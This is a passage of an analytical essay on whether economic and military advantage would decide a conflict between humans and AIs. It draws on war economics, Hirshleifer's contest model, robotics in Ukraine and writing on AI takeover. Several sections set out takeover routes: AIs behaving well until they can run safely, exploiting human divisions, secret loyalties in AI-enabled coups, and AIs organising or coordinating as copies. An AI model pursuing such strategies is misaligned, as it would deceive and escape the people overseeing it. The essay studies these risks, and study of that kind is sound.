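Until early 1942 the poorer side was winning almost everywhere. Harrison credits surprise, speed and the fighting quality of the German and Japanese forces, and thinks that with equal numbers they could have kept beating their opponents throughout the war. In his lecture *World War II* (2019), he places the turning point in the battles of Midway, Alamein and Stalingrad. After that the war became one of attrition, and the Allies could replace what they lost. From 1942 to 1944 the Allies made at least two and a half times as many weapons as the Axis in every broad category, and five times as many tanks.

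Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, finds a similar pattern in the First World War. When the United States replaced Russia among the Allies, the combined GDP of the Allied great powers rose from 1.8 to 2.5 times that of Germany and Austria-Hungary. The Allies produced fewer field guns than their enemies, but they produced 2.6 times as many aircraft, and 8,919 tanks to their enemies' 100.

Income per person mattered as well as total size. China had more people, land and output than Japan, but its economy disintegrated under attack because poor farmers had little surplus to feed soldiers and factory workers. The Soviet Union's income per person was only 40 per cent of Germany's, yet it did not collapse in 1941 and went on to devote about three-fifths of its national income to the war. Harrison attributes this to its size, Allied aid and a command economy that could force farmers to feed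 the towns. A ruthless government can apparently get far more military force from an economy than income per person would suggest.

In reply to the objection that armies win through morale and leadership, Harrison argues that these tended to even out, because defeat pushed the losing side to improve, and that the remaining difference was material. Wealth also helped a side recover from mistakes. The Allies recovered from the failed landing at Gallipoli in 1915, but Stalingrad was a loss that the Axis did not have the resources to make good.

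Two wars with many of the same participants are a small sample, and the economic balance was partly the result of strategy. In 1938 the main Axis powers had a larger combined GDP than Britain and France. They became the much poorer side because Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the United States. Economic strength also took too long to save some states. France fell in six weeks in 1940, long before American factories could make any difference. Harrison's evidence is strongest for long wars, and it suggests that a poorer side should try to win quickly or avoid fighting.

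### Rich states that barely arm

Beckley studies how much fighting power a state gets from a given military budget, and he notes that rich states may choose not to have a large one. For decades Japan had the world's second-largest economy but spent only about 1 per cent of its output on defence, because the United States protected it. Kuwait was much richer per person than Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi troops overran it in about two days. A US-led coalition drove them out the following year.

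*Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* explains restraint differently, arguing that development through free markets changes what states want, so that they move away from bloody wars over territory and towards less deadly disputes over policies and governments. This fits an economy that depends on skills and trade and gains little from extra land. It would be less reassuring about the kind of machine economy Moravec imagined, in which robot industries compete for matter, energy and space.

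### Strong states that lose small wars

The political scientist Andrew Mack pointed out in 1975 that powerful states had repeatedly lost wars to opponents who could never have threatened their territory. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) studied 197 such asymmetric conflicts from 1800 to 1998 and found that the weaker side won almost a third of them. The stronger side's share of victories fell from 88 per cent between 1800 and 1849 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1998, even though strong sides had more firepower than ever in the later period.

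Part of the explanation is that the two sides have different stakes. According to a French Ministry of Defence (2013) reading note on Arreguín-Toft's later book, the weaker side is fighting for survival and will accept great sacrifices, while the stronger side's survival isn't in question. If the war drags on, the stronger side's public or elites begin to ask why they are making sacrifices for it. The stronger side therefore has to win quickly, because the weaker side can succeed just by avoiding defeat.

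Arreguín-Toft adds that the weaker side can prolong a war through its choice of strategy. He sorts strategies into direct ones, such as conventional invasion, which target the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, such as guerrilla resistance, which target the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76.8 per cent of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same type of strategy, but only 36.4 per cent of the 22 in which they used opposite types.

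The difference is large, but 22 wars is a small sample. By a standard calculation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 57 per cent. Opposite strategies also can't explain most of the defeats, because the percentages imply that strong sides lost 35 wars in which the strategies matched and 14 in which they differed.

Guerrilla warfare also works less well against an enemy willing to attack civilians, so guerrillas depend partly on the stronger side's restraint. Arreguín-Toft calls attacking civilians "barbarism" and counts it, like guerrilla warfare, as an indirect strategy. A strong side that uses it against guerrillas has therefore matched their approach.

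Arreguín-Toft's book contrasts the American victory in Afghanistan in 2002, which took a few months, with the Soviet failure there after a decade of war. The comparison looks weaker now, because the Taliban turned to guerrilla warfare and retook the country in 2021, but that outcome supports his theory better than the original example did. The United States left because it had decided the war was no longer worth fighting, not because it had run out of money or weapons.

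### Small forces that overthrew empires

The Spanish conquests are a different kind of exception, because tiny forces destroyed states far larger and richer than themselves. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532.

Steel, horses and guns helped the Spaniards in almost every fight but were not enough on their own. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed many of his men. He returned with tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By then smallpox had spread through the city and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother. He captured Atahualpa, the one person whose orders the whole Inca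 state obeyed.

Allies, disease and the capture of a ruler could all have worked without any economic superiority, so AI may not need economic dominance to gain military dominance. A small AI side facing a richer humanity could look for divisions among people, a weapon against which they had no defence, or leaders whose orders it could control. The Tlaxcalans' experience is also a warning to anyone who would join the AI side, because they kept some privileges but still ended up under Spanish rule.

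### The paradox of power

Economists have a simple model of why the weak so often do better than their resources suggest. It uses a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, from what it spends on fighting. The most common version, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain, is

side 1's share = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

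where F1 and F2 are the two sides' fighting efforts and m is decisiveness. A side that puts in twice the effort of its opponent gets 67 per cent if m is 1, 80 per cent if m is 2 and 94 per cent if m is 4. As m grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win, as Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out.

In Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991), each side chooses how to divide its resources between fighting and production. Everything produced goes into a common pool, which the formula above divides between the two sides. Let their resources add up to 1, so the pool is 1 − F1 − F2.

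1. If side 1 moves a little effort from production to fighting, the pool shrinks, which costs side 1 its own share of the lost output.
2. In return its share of the pool rises. For each unit moved, the rise is m × (its share) × (the other side's share) / F1.
3. Side 1 does best where the gain equals the cost, which happens when F1 = m × (side 2's share) × pool. By the same reasoning, F2 = m × (side 1's share) × pool.
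4. Each side's effort is therefore proportional to the other side's share. If side 1 had the larger share, side 2 would be making the larger effort, but the larger share goes to whoever makes the larger effort. The only way out of this contradiction is for the efforts to be equal, and then each side gets half.
5. With m = 1, each side's effort is half the pool. The pool must then be 1/2 and each effort 1/4.

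The poorer side can make an effort of 1/4 only if it has at least a quarter of all resources. Incomes are therefore equal until one side has more than three times the other's resources. Up to that point, the poorer side compensates by putting a larger share of its resources into fighting and a smaller share into production.

Beyond a ratio of three to one, the poorer side puts everything it has into fighting. Call its resources r, so that F2 = r. With m = 1, the condition in step 3 becomes

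F1 = r / (F1 + r) × (1 − r − F1)

which simplifies to (F1 + r)² = r. Total fighting effort is then √r, and the poorer side's share of income is r / √r, which is also √r. A side with 1 per cent of the resources gets 10 per cent of the income.

With m = 2, the two sides' incomes are equal only if the richer side has at most twice the poorer side's resources. Beyond that ratio the equation has no equally simple solution, but when r is small the poorer side's share of income is close to (r/2)^(2/3). A side with 1 per cent of the resources gets about 3 per cent of the income. The table gives the shares for several resource ratios.

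| Poorer side's share of resources | Share of income, m = 1 | Share of income, m = 2 | Share of income, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 38% | 21% |
| 10% | 32% | 17% | 7% |
| 1% | 10% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.14% | 0.02% |

Hirshleifer attributes this to the poor having more reason to fight. A poor side loses little by neglecting its own production, since most of the pool comes from the other side. The rich side could fight harder, but it would give up more output than it gained. The richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough, as in the first three rows of the m = 4 column. Even with m = 1, though, the poorer side's share falls towards zero as the gap widens.

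*The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008), a chapter in a handbook of experimental economics, treats the paradox as a prediction to test on people in a laboratory. Such an experiment can establish whether poorer players fight harder when they know the formula, but not how decisive a real war would be, because the experimenter chooses the decisiveness parameter, m.

The answer also depends on how well each side fights. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, include a term for an advantage such as better technology or favourable terrain. If m = 1 and each unit of the richer side's effort counts for nine of the poorer side's, a side with 1 per cent of the resources gets about 3 per cent of the income instead of 10, and the richer side spends less on fighting. If Beckley is right that richer armies fight better, the basic model overstates the poorer side's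 share.

It also matters whether a "share" means a portion of the prize or a chance of winning all of it, since Hirshleifer's formula allows either. A side might be quite comfortable with 10 per cent of the world's income every year, but a 10 per cent chance of victory means a 90 per cent chance of losing everything and being unable to fight again. The model leaves out permanent defeat, because it gives the richer side no way to disarm the poorer side for good. If the richer side could do that, it would have a reason to spend more on fighting now.

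In a 1989 paper, Hirshleifer also considers a formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio. He thinks it suits wars in which the weak have refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired. A side can then surrender without losing everything, because finding and seizing it all takes a lot of effort. In one of his examples, a side that cares much less about the prize makes no effort and still keeps 6.7 per cent of it. But with the same settings, its share would fall to about 0.04 per cent if the other side tripled its effort.

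### What would change if the gap kept growing

The richer an unarmed side became relative to its rival, the less safety its restraint would offer. An economy 100 times the size of its rival can match the rival's entire output with 1 per cent of its own. In Hirshleifer's model with m = 1, the richer side spends a quarter of the two sides' combined resources on fighting when it is three times as rich, 9 per cent when it is 99 times as rich and 1 per cent when it is 9,999 times as rich. A machine economy that size could become overwhelmingly armed through a budget change that hardly anyone noticed.

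More hopefully, the same model implies that humans could become richer while losing almost all their relative power. If the poorer side's resources stay at 1 while the richer side's grow from 99 to 9,999, the poorer side's share of income falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but its actual income rises from 9 to 99 because total income has grown so much. This result holds only if the richer side can never end the contest, and a growing gap makes that assumption harder to believe.

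Victories like those in Vietnam and Afghanistan depended on the stronger side being able to go home. The winners kept or regained their own country, but never came close to conquering the United States or the Soviet Union. Humans could hope for a similar result if AIs were fighting for something they could do without. If AIs needed the land and energy that people were using, the war would be more like those the United States fought against American Indian nations than the one it fought in Vietnam. As the stronger side grew richer, continuing the war would also take a smaller share of its wealth, although nuclear weapons might let even a poor side inflict losses that wealth could not make up for.

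A poorer side that relied on skill and surprise, as Germany and Japan did, would have less time to use them against a rapidly growing economy. The Allies needed about two years to turn their resources into military strength, partly because the United States began the war largely unmobilised. An economy that doubled every year would quadruple in that time.

The advantages that worked for Cortés and Pizarro depend least on wealth, so they are the most likely to remain useful as the gap in wealth grows, and either humans or AIs might use them. Humans could look for allies among AIs that disagreed with one another, or for a flaw shared by every copy of a model. AIs could also exploit divisions among humans. An epidemic would favour AIs because it kills people and leaves machines intact, but it would also hurt the AIs if they still needed human workers to keep those machines running.

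## What changes when machines also do the fighting?

Every state that has turned wealth into military power has had to recruit, feed and train people, and has depended on them to risk their lives and obey orders. A government or a group of AIs that could make its soldiers in a factory would need much less cooperation from people.

### Why mass armies gave people bargaining power

Until the nineteenth century, food limited the size of armies. Wagons couldn't carry enough to feed a very large force, so troops lived off the land they crossed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place.

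Railways removed this limit, according to *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012). The paper covers 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, with 443 observations, each for one country in one year of war. Wartime armies were about 2 million larger on average after 1859, the year France first made major military use of railways. The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6 per cent. After 1970, when accurate cruise missiles became practical, the share fell by almost the same amount. The evidence for the fall is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and nuclear weapons may also have made large armies less useful.

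Governments that needed so many soldiers had to offer them something. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni, who argue that elites began to provide public services and take less for themselves so that people would be willing to fight in mass armies. Onorato and colleagues find that democracies at war put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in the military than other states did. This fits the idea that governments gave people benefits in return for fighting, though the difference could have other causes.

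Taxes are the best-documented concession. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) compared countries that fought in the First World War with those that stayed out, and found that mass mobilisation led to heavier taxes on the rich. Between 1913 and 1920, the average top income tax rate rose from 4 to 63 per cent in countries that mobilised and from 10 to 17 per cent in those that didn't, according to figures Daniel Hemel quotes in *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of their later book. Extending the vote had no comparable effect. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage found the same pattern for inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000.

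Scheve and Stasavage think the rich paid higher taxes because voters thought it fair that a state conscripting young men should also conscript wealth. Hemel suggests that ordinary people had more bargaining power, because armies needed soldiers and most of them came from the poor and middle classes. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, people could still win concessions from the owners of a machine army by finding another persuasive argument. On Hemel's account, a good argument might achieve little, because the owners would no longer need anything from ordinary people.

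Concessions can outlast the need that produced them. The top American income tax rate stayed above 90 per cent for more than a decade after the Korean War, and countries that ended conscription didn't abolish elections. But those countries still needed workers, taxpayers and professional soldiers. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) argues that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the resources to prevent it. The owners of an automated economy would have enormous resources to oppose such taxes.

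### The soldier's veto

People in an armed force can also stop an order by refusing to carry it out. This soldier's veto mattered in Seoul on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes what several officers did:

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let the troops' helicopters cross Seoul's airspace, because nobody would give him a clear reason for the flight. This delayed them by 40 minutes.
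- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to remove lawmakers from the building. He told his soldiers to wait on the other side of a bridge.
- Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other legal officers objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers.

The delays gave enough lawmakers time to reach the chamber, and at 01:02 they voted to end martial law. The soldiers were heavily armed but didn't fire at citizens. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, and a criminal court convicted him in February 2026, according to Just Security.

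The vote alone might not have been enough. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that in 1952 a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution. In 2024 many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and some actively resisted.

Soldiers who refuse orders often fail to stop a ruler. Even in South Korea, some army corps sent troops when others refused. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but his superiors replaced him and other units killed hundreds of people, perhaps more. A ruler can look for obedient units, pay soldiers well or recruit them from groups that dislike the protesters.

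Still, a ruler who needs many people's help runs a larger risk that somebody will refuse. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI model replace the officers and all respond identically, the chance is only 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real officers influence one another. But replacing many separate judgements with one makes the outcome depend heavily on how the designers trained that model.

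### From factory to army

A human soldier takes about 18 years to grow up and months or years to train. A robot could leave the factory with already-trained software, and every later improvement could reach the whole force at once. One per cent of annual American output, about $300 billion, would buy 10 million robots at the $30,000 price Binder uses for an industrial robot. The US armed forces, including reserves, have a little over 2 million people. General-purpose robots aren't built for fighting, and weapons, transport and communications would add a lot to the cost. Factories currently can't make anywhere near 10 million such robots a year, but once they could, money would become the main limit on an army's size.

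Machine armies would also weaken one of the main protections that poor societies have had against rich ones. Andrew Mack argued that strong states lose small wars because their people tire of sacrifices when their own survival isn't at stake. If a state lost robots instead of soldiers, its public might tolerate a long war. The public would still care about the expense and whether the war could be won, but guerrillas facing machines would lose much of their influence over the enemy's will to fight.

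A remotely controlled robot lets its operator fight without risking death, but the operator can still refuse to fire. An autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets needs no operator to fire it, so no operator can refuse. Officers could still refuse to deploy it, but fewer people would have the power to refuse. Humans would lose that power completely only if machines also took over planning, command and maintenance.

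### How automated war was by late 2026

The war in Ukraine is the largest test of military robots so far. In 2024, Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones, which pilots fly by watching video from the drone's camera. It planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025.

Ground robots started later and have spread quickly. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) reports Ukrainian defence ministry figures for missions in which they carried supplies or evacuated the wounded. The number rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August, doubling about every four months. Ukraine is short of soldiers and uses the robots to keep them away from the most dangerous routes.

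Fighting on the ground is harder to automate. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an attack in which Russian drones defeated the robots. Axe doesn't think the defeat matters much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and a later attack might get through. A Ukrainian company that makes both robots and armoured vehicles is more cautious, and says in *Robots won't replace armored vehicles* (Mukhina, 2026) that robots complement armoured vehicles but don't replace them.

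Russia uses ground robots too, and loses many of them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reports that over 3,000 were hit between January and mid-September, including more than 500 in August. Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) puts the Ukrainian claim at over 4,000 by late November. The Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally was only 3,213 for the whole period since 2022, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Ukraine also says the losses have forced Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs again, so an army still needs people to take over when it runs out of robots.

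Military writers describe a machine's autonomy by the human's role in its decisions. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) explains the usual terms. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve any significant action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. An air-defence system might shoot at incoming rockets automatically but leave the decision to a person when it detects an aircraft. Humans fall off the loop when events move too fast for them to supervise. Most drones and ground robots in Ukraine still have a remote operator. Some drones can follow a target by themselves after the operator has chosen it, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link.

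Governments want weapons with more autonomy. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but had delivered hundreds by then, according to press reports. A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve every shot. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

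No treaty sets a general limit on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons couldn't agree to negotiate a legally binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the talks will continue until 2028. The use of military robots could change considerably in those two years, since Ukraine's monthly robot missions more than tripled in seven months.

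Humans still command all these forces. They decide whether to go to war, set the objectives and can order a retreat. The evidence from Ukraine shows that machines can quickly take over dangerous work within a human army, but not that an army could do without humans.

### Could AIs win through numbers alone?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs only about as capable as skilled humans could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it, because there would be so many of them. Unlike many stories about AI defeating humanity, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, doesn't rely on a superintelligence that invents an irresistible weapon.

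His estimate relies on training a model taking far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and do research that let each computer run more copies.

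The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million copies instead of 300 million. But copies could also work without sleep, for 8,760 hours a year compared with about 2,000 for someone with a full-time job, so 300 million copies could do the work of about 1.3 billion people. Li and Bye estimate that two years of new hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents, which makes Karnofsky's figure look reasonable. However, those agents use today's models, and many different companies and customers would control them.

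Numbers also don't guarantee victory, as Britain's rule over India showed. Millions of excellent programmers without weapons couldn't hold a city. Karnofsky replies that AIs could earn money, recruit human allies and operate robots and military equipment remotely. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that software can't be dangerous, but the people on that planet would have their own power supply, while AIs run on computers in buildings that humans own and can enter.

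Karnofsky accepts that humans could shut down the main concentrations of servers if the threat became obvious. The AIs in his scenario would therefore have to behave well until they had somewhere safe to run, perhaps on property held by human allies. He expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting quickly once people see a chance of success. This part of his argument is the least certain, because a very large conspiracy would have to stay hidden while it acquired buildings, power and equipment. It becomes more plausible if humans have already given AIs control of many robots and weapons, which Karnofsky expects to happen by default because it would be profitable.

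He also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, so no single one could win. He thinks this balance of power wouldn't help if the AIs on every side joined together against humans. That is true, but it assumes that they would coordinate. If half the AIs stayed loyal, humans would have about as many AIs as their enemies, plus most of the existing weapons. His argument is a good reason to believe that a united population of human-level AIs would be a serious military threat, but it gives no reason to expect them to unite.

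### What a machine army would need to keep going

An AI side could fight for a while with equipment that people had built. To keep fighting without people, it would need electricity, spare parts, new chips, and the metals and chemicals that go into them. People do essential work at every stage of supplying these. They repair power lines, replace failed parts in data centres, drive mining equipment and maintain the machines in chip factories.

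Chips would be especially hard to replace. One Dutch company, ASML, uses parts from thousands of suppliers to build all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Most of those chips are made in Taiwan. An AI might design better chips than any human engineer but have no way to make them.

These shortages would take effect at different speeds. A data centre cut off from the grid usually has backup fuel for only a few days. Its chips could last for years, so an AI side with a secure power supply could manage without new ones for some time. Robots in combat wouldn't last nearly as long. At a hypothetical loss rate of 5 per cent a month, a force of one million robots would need 600,000 replacements a year, more than the 500,000 humanoid robots a year that Epoch AI thinks current supply chains for precision gears could support. High losses would make a machine army depend on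 its factories and their human workers.

AI independence, the fraction of its output an AI could produce without humans, therefore matters more in a long war than in a short one. An AI side with very low independence might still win quickly. It would then have a strong reason to keep people alive, but it could force them to work for it, as Germany did in the countries it occupied during the Second World War.

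Workers can resist too. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, and the elected government fled. The army refused to fight the rebels, but a general strike shut down transport and utilities, officials refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. Human workers could resist an AI side in the same way if it still needed their labour. They would lose that leverage as robots became able to repair power stations, data centres and one another. Progress in robotics therefore matters at least as much as progress in reasoning for judging when AIs could survive a war with humans.

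### Force before wealth

AIs might also gain military power before economic power. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought enslaved boys, mostly Turkic, and trained them as elite cavalry called Mamluks. In 1250 a group of Mamluks murdered the sultan, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. They took control of the country's wealth because they already had its best army.

AIs could follow a similar path if governments put them in charge of enough weapons. They wouldn't need to own a factory or earn any money first. They would succeed only if they acted together and humans had no quick way to take back control. The Mamluks lived and trained together and felt strong loyalty to one another. It is much less certain that AIs from different makers would be loyal to one another, but a country that used one model throughout its armed forces would make it easier for its AIs to coordinate.

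Slow economic change would offer little protection against this, because armies at war can automate much faster than the rest of the economy. American productivity grew only slowly in 2026, while Ukraine's robot missions were doubling every four months. Most of those robots carry supplies under human control, so their rapid growth doesn't mean that AIs are close to commanding an army. Zweibelson expects rivalry between states to override ethical and legal objections, because each state will fear that its competitors are building the same weapons. A state that insists on human approval for every shot may also lose to one that doesn't.

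### When a few people command the machines

Soldiers can refuse orders, and replacing them with obedient machines would remove that check without any AI rebellion. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Someone planning a coup has always needed many supporters, and replacing soldiers and officials with AIs would remove that need. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military and government AIs be loyal to him personally. A developer could give AIs a secret loyalty that persists when other organisations use them. Or a few people at a leading company or in a government could have sole access to AIs that were much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons development and cyber operations.

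Their proposed safeguards are meant to provide a check like the Korean officers' refusals. Developers would train AIs to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. Independent experts would inspect models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions would have access to the most powerful systems so that each could check the others. Governments would avoid making their armed forces depend on AIs that answer to one person.

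An AI that obeys every order gives its commander complete power over everyone else, but allowing it to refuse illegal orders is also risky. The AI would have to judge which orders are illegal, and if its judgement or its goals are bad, it may refuse a legitimate order to stand down. Designers could ease this trade-off by allowing an AI to refuse to attack but never to refuse to stop. This would prevent some of the worst outcomes, although a usurper could still use the stop order to disable the forces defending the government.

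A human coup could also lead to an AI coup. One contributor to the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AIs to seize power would have to trust them, and couldn't easily use other people to control them at the same time. If the AIs were misaligned, they could take power for themselves. If they instead handed it to the person who gave the orders, that would be some evidence that alignment had worked, but everyone else would still have lost their say in government.

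## Would AIs form a side of their own?

Hundreds of millions of AIs would threaten humanity only if they fought on the same side. Grouping them under the name "machine intelligence" does not make them one party, just as Europeans share a name but have spent much of their history fighting one another. AIs from different companies, doing different jobs for different owners, would have to pool their strength and use it against people in general, rather than against one another or for one group of people against another.

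### How AIs could organise

Goldstein considers the objection that AIs couldn't wage a war without a government. He replies that they might form one, and that they could fight without one. He thinks a war requires only enough collective decision-making to build power that rivals a human state's.

He imagines AI organisation starting small, perhaps with a strike by AIs that work for the same company. They might then pool money for things that benefit all of them, such as research on AI capabilities, and hold online votes on how to spend it. Next they could pay for a police force to protect ordinary AIs from rogue humans and AIs, and the force might grow until it could resist a small human state. With such a force, the organisation could tax its members. Digital currencies would let AIs hold common funds without a human government's help, and the organisation could use cyberattacks to punish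 any AI that refused to contribute.

The early steps look harder than this sketch suggests. Strikes work when employers can't easily replace the strikers, but a company whose AIs stopped working could retrain them, go back to an earlier version or rent a competitor's model. Pooled research would benefit every AI whether or not it had paid, so each would have a reason to let the others pay. The research might also produce better AIs that replaced the ones that funded it. Governments would probably notice an AI police force while it was still small enough to shut down.

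Goldstein's other route, through very large AI corporations, avoids most of these problems because a corporation can grow rich and organised without breaking any law. The East India Company is a human precedent. By 1803 it had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. But it fought for its own shareholders, not for companies in general, and a powerful AI corporation might likewise treat other AIs as competitors.

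Goldstein's second reply is that AIs could fight a civil war. Most wars and war casualties today come from civil wars, and rebels don't need a government to start one. He compares humans and AIs to two ethnic groups in one country, with the AIs perhaps fighting as loosely coordinated guerrillas. States with weak institutions would be most at risk, and a victory in one could create an AI state that later fought others. However, weak states also tend to have unreliable electricity and few large data centres, so AIs might find it especially hard to operate in the countries they could most easily overthrow, unless they could run on computers elsewhere.

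### Why the front line might run somewhere else

Even if AIs can organise, they may not form a side made up only of AIs. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi (2026) points out that most ways of dividing the world into groups, including most of the natural ones, never lead to war. Men and women are obvious groups with some conflicting interests, but they have never fought a war against each other, because nearly everyone has close ties to the other group. Assadi asks why the natural division would be between AIs and humans rather than between coalitions that each include both.

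Ten governments and ten families of AI models could split into two camps in 524,287 ways, and only one of those puts all the governments on one side and all the models on the other. The splits aren't equally likely, so this count doesn't give the probability of an AI bloc, but anyone who predicts that particular split has to give a reason for it.

Assadi also thinks wars of extermination have unusual causes. Some come from irrational ideology, as the Holocaust did. Others come from a capacity for violence that a group built up as a deterrent and then used to keep its threats credible. He says the first cause doesn't match the usual worry about AI, and the second gives no reason for all the AIs to be on one side. Once human labour is obsolete, he adds, the rival coalitions might consist entirely of AIs. People wouldn't necessarily be safe in that case, because they could be killed as bystanders.

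How AIs enter society may matter a great deal. Assadi argues that AIs and humans have such different skills that they will work together for a long time before AIs can do everything. If many kinds of AI gradually join organisations alongside humans, they will have human partners and AI rivals. He thinks AIs would be more likely to take everything from humans if a powerful, clearly separate AI society suddenly met human society. The nearest historical case he finds is the British colonisation of Tasmania, where the colonists killed many of the inhabitants and moved most of the survivors to a penal colony.

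Living and working together doesn't always prevent war, though. In Rwanda, Hutus and Tutsis spoke the same language, lived in the same villages and often married each other, but in 1994 Hutu extremists organised a genocide of the Tutsis. The line between humans and AIs could also appeal to anyone building a coalition because nobody can cross it. A group that seizes land or wealth has to stop the losers from joining it afterwards and claiming a share. That is easier when members differ from outsiders in a way that outsiders can't change.

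### How the law could create an AI bloc

Assadi warns that people could give AIs a reason to unite by denying all of them rights. An AI that proves theorems and one that runs a shipping line have no goal in common, but if the law forbids both to own anything and lets their owners delete them at will, both gain from changing it. Assadi compares this to slavery. In 1804, after the Haitian revolution, the country's ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the remaining French. Goldstein likewise thinks that enslaving AIs would give them a powerful incentive to start a civil war.

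Dessalines did spare Polish soldiers who had come to fight for France, some of whom had changed sides. Even in that war, people could sometimes escape their group's fate by helping the other side.

The comparison with slavery assumes that AIs would want freedom or property for themselves. An AI that only wanted to do what its users asked would have no grievance. Even AIs that had grievances would still need to organise. Slavery lasted for centuries in many countries, and Haiti's revolution is the only slave revolt that founded a lasting state.

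Assadi's remedy is to give AIs property rights, so that they have a stake in the laws that protect everyone's property. This would remove a motive for forming a bloc, but the bank accounts, contracts and companies that came with those rights would make Goldstein's route to collective action much easier. The remedy looks best if AIs already have strong goals of their own and could acquire resources without legal rights. If they don't have such goals yet, it gives them means they would otherwise lack. Goldstein suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a new democratic AI state. Assadi's reasoning favours making them citizens of existing countries, because a separate AI state would create the border between AIs and humans that he hopes to avoid.

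### Would copies of one model stick together?

AIs could form a bloc more easily if most of them were copies of a few models. Copies start with the same knowledge and dispositions, so each can predict the others fairly well by considering what it would do itself. Human rebels usually have to guess how many others will join them. A copy might also accept its own deletion if it expected other copies to keep pursuing the same goal.

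Similarity among AIs makes a revolt less predictable, but not always more likely. Suppose a revolt needs at least 600 of 1,000 AIs to join. If each has a 50 per cent chance of joining and they decide independently, about 500 will join and the revolt will almost certainly fail. If they are copies that all make the same choice, the revolt has a 50 per cent chance of success. But if each has a 70 per cent chance of joining, independent AIs will almost certainly succeed, while copies will have only a 70 per cent chance.

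Copies can also have the same kind of goal and still come into conflict. If each copy wants its own employer's ships to arrive first, copies working for rival shipping lines are opponents. Copies can cooperate if they all want as many theorems proved as possible, no matter who proves them.

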